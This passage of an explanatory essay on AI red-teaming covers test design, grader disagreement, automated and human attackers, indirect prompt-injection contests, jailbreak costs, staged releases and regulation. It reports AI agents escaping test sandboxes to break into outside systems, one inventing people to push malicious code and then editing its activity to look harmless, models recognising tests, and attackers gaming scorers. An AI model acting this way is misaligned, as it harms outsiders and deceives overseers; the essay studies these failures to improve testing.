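Testers then need instructions, a deadline and a particular version of the model. An early version without safeguards reveals dangerous abilities while there is still time to respond, but it is harder to use and behaves differently from the finished product. The released product gives the most realistic test, but by then the public is using it too. Access through a programming interface lets testers run scripts, while the ordinary chat window shows them what users will see.

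A common mistake at this stage is to test something different from what the company releases, and even small differences can matter. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 responds to harmful requests in its consumer app, using a "near-final" version of the standing instructions that the app gives the model. On the same requests, the model answered harmlessly 94.7% of the time without those instructions and 99.5% with them.

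### Attacking and grading

Each crowdworker in the 2022 study held a short conversation with the chatbot, typically of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Showing two answers doubled the opportunities to catch a bad one, and the workers' choices gave the researchers data for training a safer model. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful).

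A model can now play the part of a human red-teamer. Anthropic uses a model version without safeguards for this. It can call the model under test up to 400 times, gets a signal when the safeguards block a request, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as stealing data from a test machine, and software checks whether the attacking model achieved it.

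Human and automated attackers can both produce misleading results. Most of the 2022 crowdworkers found the job through a platform that paid them by the task, and some saved time by repeatedly filling in the same template for insults. Automated attackers can exploit mistakes in the scoring software, so Anthropic has a separate grader check for cheating.

Tests of models that act on computers can also cause real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

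After the attacks, graders decide which attempts succeeded and how serious each success was. They often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure.

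Automated graders are faster, but they disagree too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found only five with their own definition of harm. They then gave eight graders from those papers the same 1,040 answers from two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one kind of attack. All eight graders classed 918 answers as failed attacks and 10 as successful ones. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human grader had counted as successes.

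The choice of grader changed which model looked safer. One grader found more successful attacks on Llama-2 than on Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while another found more on Llama-3 (7.7% against 3.5%). The human grader found little difference between the models. The first grader had missed fake news and fake reviews, and the second had counted refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons as successful attacks. Only one person did the human grading, so it isn't a perfect standard, but the refusals were clearly not successful attacks.

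A success rate counts trivial and dangerous successes equally. Anthropic therefore grades each jailbreak on how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

Severity also depends on the company's own rules. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy permitted the requests in all 11, although in four cases the testers then obtained a working exploit with a weaker model's help. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards by its own policy, though it may be right that the weaker model could have produced the exploits alone.

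### Fixing, retesting and deciding on release

Developers first decide whether a finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. They can then retrain the model, add a filter or change how they monitor accounts. Ahmad and colleagues recommend also turning the finding into a test that the company can easily repeat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write variations on the testers' prompts. An automated classifier then checked that the system either refused each prompt or rewrote it acceptably before generating an image.

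A fix can make the model less useful. Ganguli and colleagues trained a scoring model on the crowdworkers' choices, had the chatbot generate 16 answers each time, and showed only the two with the lowest harm scores. Of the four kinds of chatbot they tested, this one was the hardest to attack, but its answers tended to be evasive. Anthropic accepts a similar tradeoff with Fable 5.1, whose filters still block some harmless security work.

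A fix can also be too narrow. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter stops that technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure is good evidence that the filter stops the reported technique, but much weaker evidence that it stops variations. A retest should therefore repeat the old attack, give attackers time to get around the fix, and check that ordinary requests still work.

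Scores from different rounds are comparable only if the test stays the same. Before testing Fable 5.1 with its automated attacker, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the grader that looks for cheating. It then reran the test on three earlier models, because a change in the score could otherwise have come from the new tasks.

The last step is deciding whether to release, delay or restrict the model. Under its framework, OpenAI deploys a model only if the remaining risk is at an acceptable level, after adding further safeguards if necessary. It also records why it accepts the remaining risk and what could invalidate that judgement.

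This step is weak because the developer usually sets the threshold, interprets the tests and decides on the release, and has commercial reasons to go ahead. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, say that red-teaming needs thresholds that outsiders specify. Even thorough testing can leave a model vulnerable. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 went through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and outside adversarial testing before its launch, but these did not prevent the jailbreak that led to export controls.

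### Experts, crowds, bounties and automated attackers

Developers can choose among several kinds of tester, and the cheapest attempts are not always the most informative.

| Testers | Cost | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | High, since the company pays for skilled time | Deep but narrow | High within their own field |
| Crowds | Low per attempt | Broad for everyday harms, thin for technical ones | Uneven, with much repetition |
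| Paid bounties | Rewards for successes, plus staff time to check submissions | Whatever attracts the participants | Potentially high, because outsiders bring their own methods |
| Automated attackers | Very low per attempt once built | Broad within the categories their designers chose | Mostly variations on known attacks |

In 2022, Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, all 38,961 attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000, excluding the researchers' time. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the attacks were less varied than one would expect from the number of workers.

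Participants in a bounty are not paid for failed attempts. SC Media reports that a public bounty on Fable 5 attracted about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two narrow jailbreaks. A bounty can reach people the company would never have thought to hire, but a participant who finds a powerful jailbreak may keep or sell it if the reward is too small.

Automated attackers are much cheaper. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) presents a system that attacks AI agents and generates each successful attack for at most $0.10. Its first 500 successes covered all nine categories of risk and all 12 attack strategies. They also covered more than 95 of the 108 possible combinations of category and strategy for one of its two kinds of attack, and more than 65 for the other. But the system's designers wrote both lists, so even covering every combination would not show that the lists include every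 risk or strategy.

Experience with ordinary computer networks supports the same conclusion. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that one version of an AI agent cost $18.21 an hour, compared with about $60 an hour for an average American professional's salary. The agent reported minor configuration errors on one system but overlooked a more serious flaw.

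The number of attacks is a poor measure of an automated red-teaming system. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead counts distinct, confirmed weaknesses found per unit of time, measures how much each differs from known attacks, and has experts check a sample for false alarms.

Comparing human attackers with automated ones is even harder. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the average human success rate, while automated methods may make orders of magnitude more attempts. The average participant's success is also a poor measure of the danger, because one skilled person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else.

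*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) favours combining manual and automated testing, because manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent, but people still provide strategic judgement. A sensible division is for experts to find new kinds of attack and judge how dangerous they are, and for software to generate variations and rerun the attacks whenever the model changes.

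### What a run of failures supports

Suppose that testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of success, the probability of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3,000</sup> ≈ 0.1%

If n attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 successes, and a popular service may quickly receive that many requests.

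An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the success rate is only 0.1%, about 700 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

Test attempts are rarely independent. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 methods, each tried 100 times, and each method either always works or always fails, the testers have made only 30 informative attempts. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to 9.5%, and it applies to the share of similar methods that would work, not the share of requests.

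Real attackers also learn from refusals, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. They share what works, so one discovery can lead to thousands of successes by other people. And they choose methods they expect to work, whereas the formula assumes that future attempts resemble the test. Some real-world conditions favour the defender. For example, the developer of a hosted model can close an account after repeated suspicious requests, so an attacker may never make 100 attempts.

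The same caution applies to large exercises. 10a Labs, another of Anthropic's contractors, ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1 without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon. The formula would give an upper bound of about 0.045%, but only for prompts like the ones 10a Labs chose, and a determined attacker would look for different ones.

How much the success rate matters depends on the harm. For insults, a developer may reasonably care most about how often they occur, but one successful request for a usable biological weapon could be a disaster.

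### What outside testers can see and do

Outside testers can check a developer's claims, but the developer largely decides how closely they can look. The simplest limit is time. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, which is less than two working weeks for one person. If 1,000 users each attacked the model for an hour after its release, they would spend more than 13 times as long in total.

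Outside testers also need a version without filters to separate a model's abilities from its safeguards. If they have only the public product, they may be unable to tell whether a model that refuses a task could have done it. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with safety training, without it, or both.

Logs would help testers find out what caused a refusal. Fable 5.1's protection against hacking has two stages. A detector screens the model's internal activity, and a second model examines suspicious conversations and helps decide whether to block them. The main model can also refuse on its own. Testers who see only the final answer don't know which of these stopped them, so they may credit the whole system when only one part stopped the request. If that part later fails or changes, their result no longer holds.

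Legal protection matters because red-teaming looks like misuse. Anthropic lists red-teaming and bug bounties among the "high-risk dual use" activities it expected Fable 5 to block, since only the person's identity and authorisation distinguish a legitimate test from an attack. Researchers without permission may be blocked by the filters, lose their accounts or face legal claims, so they might sensibly avoid the most important tests.

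A company can reduce that risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith under stated rules. The promise covers only the company's own claims, so it would not protect a tester whose experiment reached another organisation's computers, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did in 2026, or one who broke a criminal law.

Testers who want deeper access usually have to sign a contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that the terms are rarely public and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the testers may publish. Secrecy can be justified, for example to keep a new jailbreak from spreading before the developer fixes it. But if a developer can also hold back embarrassing findings, the published reports will make its models look safer than they are.

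Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential information and also examine the organisation. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors would be able to rule out serious deception by the company.

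Brundage and colleagues also call for clear liability rules. They want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it remains valid, since an accurate result may become misleading within days or weeks. Outside testers therefore need a way to learn of important changes and continued access to repeat their tests.

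## What red-teaming has found, and what it misses

Red teams have bypassed the safeguards of almost every model they have seriously attacked. Models differ mainly in how much effort this takes, which testers measure in attempts, hours or dollars.

### A public competition that broke all 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-teaming contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are models that use tools such as databases or shopping sites to carry out tasks. Gray Swan, a company that hosts such contests, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The organisers put 22 models from eight companies into 44 simulated settings, each with something the agent must not do, such as disclose another patient's medical records. Participants competed for $171,800 in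 prizes.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, at a cost of less than $3 each in prize money. They got every model to break rules repeatedly, and they broke each of the 44 rules at least once. The published average success rate of 12.7% is higher because it is calculated per user session instead of per attempt. The count of successes may be slightly too high, because software judged the submissions first and experts reviewed appeals. Participants had good reason to appeal a rejected attack but none to report a wrongly accepted one.

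Participants did much better when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or log file. These indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly to the agent. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct ones in 4.2%. Indirect attacks are also harder to police, because the account the developer would suspend belongs to the victim.

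The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One attempt per rule broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them on most models. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more resistant to attack.

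All of those models are now old. Gray Swan now runs a regular contest on indirect attacks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty that tests agents inside the software that companies deploy.

### Hours and dollars

AISI's own experts also look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reports that the time AISI needed to find such a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system was still vulnerable. If the search first took ten minutes, a 40-fold increase would bring it to less than seven hours, so one expert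 could still find a jailbreak in a working day.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Its testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, which implies that the weakest model cost about $140 or less to break.

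These figures don't show whether a finding led to a better model, and companies rarely publish enough to trace a change to a particular exercise. One exception is OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with AISI, whose testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of the reports led to fixes. Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 is also easy to trace, but the company added it only after the release.

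### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested can pass the test and still misbehave in ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in one. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

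Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised the same problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with that report was that test recognition might have weakened Anthropic's evidence that the model behaves as intended (METR 2026, summary).

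A model can also mistake a real setting for a test. In the cybersecurity tests during which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. If Claude believed this, it may have behaved worse than it would have in a setting it knew to be real. AISI had a similar problem with an incident in its own tests, because it could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

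Whether a model can detect that it is being tested matters less when the tester is trying to get something dangerous out of it. If a tester gets the model to produce a working exploit despite its safeguards, the exploit works whether or not the model detected the test. Detection mainly casts doubt on tests of how a model tends to behave, when those tests find no problems. Developers can reduce this doubt by building tests from real work, but they can't easily show that they have removed it.

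### Weak elicitation and short testing windows

The design of a test can also hold a model back. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest with 13 models and 37 forbidden behaviours. The organisers ran all but three of the models without step-by-step reasoning, to make the comparison fairer to models that lack it. The results may therefore not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on.

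The error is probably small for safeguards. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly harder to break and made almost no difference to o3-mini. The error could be much larger for capabilities, because extra reasoning often determines whether a model can finish a hard task. A developer can allow for this by adding safeguards before the measured capability reaches a dangerous level, but to choose the margin, it needs some idea of how much the tests underestimate capability.

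Time is a separate limit. Suppose that a jailbreak takes an expert 200 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability of finding it within t hours is

1 − e<sup>−t/200</sup>

By this calculation, the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent attacking Claude Fable 5.1 would give a 31% chance of finding it. Attackers who spend a combined 1,000 hours after the release would have a chance of over 99%. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 has the same limitation, since a criminal group or a government could spend far more.

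The best reply is to keep testing after release, as bounties and recurring contests do.

### Long tasks, and tests that cause harm

Some faults appear only when an agent works on its own for a long time. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks it uses to test hacking skills. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access on, which was its normal practice. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

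AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind.

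A test that graded only whether the agent solved the challenge would have missed all of this, and a small test might have missed it too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the Mythos 5 actions in nine of that model's 43 runs, or 21%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was one run in 35. If each run independently had a one-in-35 chance of going wrong, a test of ten runs would miss the fault about 75% of the time. The true figure is uncertain because the runs were not fully independent, since some agents found what others had left.

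AISI's design contributed to the problem. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI found no real-world harm, mainly because the maintainer rejected the code and another person opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm.

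Anthropic's own incidents happened because a mistake by Anthropic and its evaluation partner left supposedly closed tests connected to the internet, whereas AISI had deliberately allowed access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026, which that search had missed, so even a developer with full access can overlook harm that its own tests have caused. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding anything else as serious.

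AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. These changes are sensible, but tighter containment can weaken elicitation. AISI had allowed internet access because human attackers have it, and a model without it may appear less capable than it is.

Evaluators can also study long tasks by examining agents already in use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. Such assessments can reveal problems that a staged test would not, but only after the agents have started working on the company's own systems.

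### Fixes that cover only the cases found

Blocking a reported attack does not remove the weakness behind it. In the 2025 competition, one attack could be reused by changing only the harmful request, and it broke 58% of the rules on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that worked on more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company often had the same weaknesses.

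Shared weaknesses could also help defenders, because repairing the common cause could stop many attacks at once. To check whether a fix repairs that cause or only blocks known attacks, a developer needs to test it against attacks that were not used to build it. Gray Swan and AISI therefore planned to keep their attacks on a private leaderboard and refresh them through further contests.

A safeguard can also pass its tests but be missing from some of the places where people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A red team attacking the public product would have met working filters and missed the gap. Finding it required checking how the company had set up each route to the model.

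### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) is a good example of how much an outsider can learn. In its August report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act in ways their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

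The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

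The reviewers had only Anthropic's report, so they could not check the evidence itself. Reviewers in that position can find a gap in the argument, but they may not notice that the company left out a test or misread a result. Their agreement is therefore a judgement about Anthropic's argument and gives little independent evidence about the models.

In November, METR had much deeper access than the October reviewers for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore had to take more on trust than they did with the October review, whose reviewers could publish everything they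 wrote.

The deeper access produced a more pointed result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic also reported that it had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report.

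Reviews can at least lead a company to revise its argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It also issued an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the public report.

### Security theatre or a higher cost of misuse

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues (2024) compared exercises in industry with the research literature. They found little agreement on what an exercise should cover, how to judge its results or what should happen afterwards. They accept that companies may do effective work in private, but they object to treating red-teaming as a solution to every risk. They think this comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much better.

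The best evidence that red-teaming helps is that jailbreaks now take more time and effort. If an expert needs hours to break a model whose predecessor took minutes, many ordinary misusers will give up or get caught. AISI's and FAR.AI's figures don't prove that testing caused the improvement, since developers were also adding filters and watching accounts more closely. But more capable models do not seem to become harder to break automatically, because capability and resistance to attack were only loosely related in the 2025 competition. The gains therefore probably came from deliberate work on safeguards, and it is hard to see how developers could do that work without attacks to test it against.

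The hundredfold difference between FAR.AI's four models shows that safeguards can be more than theatre. Developers can make misuse much harder, but some had not done so. An attacker can choose the easiest model to misuse that is good enough for the task, so strong safeguards on one model protect the public only to the extent that less guarded models lack its capabilities.

Feffer and colleagues' criticism is justified when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model without disclosing who attacked it, for how long, or what changed as a result. The criticism applies less to tests that measure how hard a model is to break, because other testers can repeat the measurement on the next model and see whether it is harder to break.

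### What a finding obliges anyone to do

Rules that call for testing do not always require anyone to act on the results.

| | Role of outside testers | What an unacceptable result requires | Status and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the safety chapter of its code for general-purpose models | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Signatories reduce the risk before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model | Enforceable since August 2026; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
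| California's SB 53 | Large developers disclose how far they used any | Whatever the developer's own framework requires | In force since January 2026; $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Due to take effect in January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Company frameworks | The company decides | The company decides, and can change its rules | No penalty unless a law makes the framework binding |
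| January 2026 audit proposal | Independent auditors get deep access to private information | Auditors report to the company's leaders and sometimes to regulators | A proposal only |

The EU has the strongest rules. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, to carry out adversarial testing and document it. A voluntary code, separate from the one on marking content, has a safety chapter that sets out a way to comply. Signatories largely decide for themselves, in advance, what level of risk is acceptable. They must act if a result is unacceptable, and they must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

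SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

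A red-team finding is usually not an incident under this law, so a company could find a serious weakness and have no duty to report it as one. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or other actual harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The AISI case would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and the agent was deceiving outsiders rather than its developer.

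New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and is much closer to California's law.

Both state laws therefore depend heavily on what companies promise in their own frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute about those promises. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written alongside its main safety policy, contained nothing binding on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary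 for flexibility.

Amodei has a point, because a rule written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly. But a company that can change its threshold after seeing the results has made a much weaker promise than one that must stop. A law that enforces the framework can punish a company for ignoring its current rules, but does little to keep it from weakening them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own promises. They define four assurance levels, and recommend the first for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's October review probably reached no higher than the first level, since it relied on a single document from Anthropic. METR had far more access for its November work, which was closer to the second level.

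The proposal also partly addresses the problem of redaction. Auditors could publish a shortened report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators, so that people with authority see the evidence withheld from the public. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want other ways to pay for audits, because an auditor who depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise it. They acknowledge that audits cannot replace regulation. An auditor can show that a company has missed a standard, but the company needs a strong reason to meet it, such as a legal duty or the risk of losing insurance or customers.

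## Staged access to hosted models

A company that cannot rule out serious faults before launch can start with a small group of users. It watches how they use the model, fixes problems, and admits a larger group when the results are good enough. It can stop expanding access at any step, and with a hosted model it can also withdraw access by closing accounts or switching the model off. Companies can also release features in stages, for instance by withholding fine-tuning at first.

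A pilot with a small group of users reveals common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a pilot of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of encountering it. A service with a million conversations a day would encounter it about ten times on the first day. Vetted users also have little reason to attack the safeguards, so a pilot without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop people who try to break them.

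Staging can also let defenders use a dangerous capability to protect themselves before attackers get it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access".

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). It feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and disinformation. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began to call this a "staged release" only in May, so the plan took shape after OpenAI first decided to withhold the model.

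OpenAI expected larger models to write more coherently and therefore to be more useful to people who would misuse them. According to a paper quoted by VentureBeat, the company wanted time to analyse the risks and learn from the smaller models before releasing the larger ones. In August, OpenAI (2019) added that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the full model, but it did not specify how much misuse would be enough.

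In November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that the company had also found that people considered GPT-2's writing convincing and that the model could be fine-tuned for misuse. Other developers had already released larger models, but OpenAI completed its staged release to give other developers a full test case.

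The staged release of GPT-2 is a limited test case. OpenAI was publishing weights, so it could not reverse any step and could easily have missed misuse. Some researchers praised the delay as a sensible precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The outcome is compatible with both views, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February 2019.

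### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model had also written many exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help.

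Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could repair the software. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined Project Glasswing, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

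Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs before it offered models of this class to everyone. It was therefore staging the model and its safeguards separately. Trusted partners would learn what Mythos Preview could do, while Anthropic planned to test new safeguards through public use of a less capable model from its Opus series, where a failure would do less harm.

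On 2 June Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### How dangerous the model was

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiles the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, since an attacker has to do both.

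The evidence on exploitation is fairly strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models nearly equal, but they used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. These limitations may also explain why Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, matched Mythos in outside tests.

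The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and made four reports that were not vulnerabilities. The security specialist Bruce Schneier denies in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

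CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says that the intelligence services of major powers have probably had similar abilities for years, and that Mythos mainly makes them cheaper. The model therefore probably changed little for those services, but that is a poor reason to release it to everyone, because lower costs matter most to people who could not previously afford the skill. One early user told Insurance Journal that Mythos found more than earlier models did, even with less detailed instructions.

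Epoch AI concludes that if such capabilities became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The danger was therefore real, but Mythos was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, on which leading models would have reached this level around November 2026 anyway. Restricting Mythos could give defenders months to prepare, and the value of the restriction depended on how they used that time.

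### How many flaws were repaired

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many they had repaired in total, though Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

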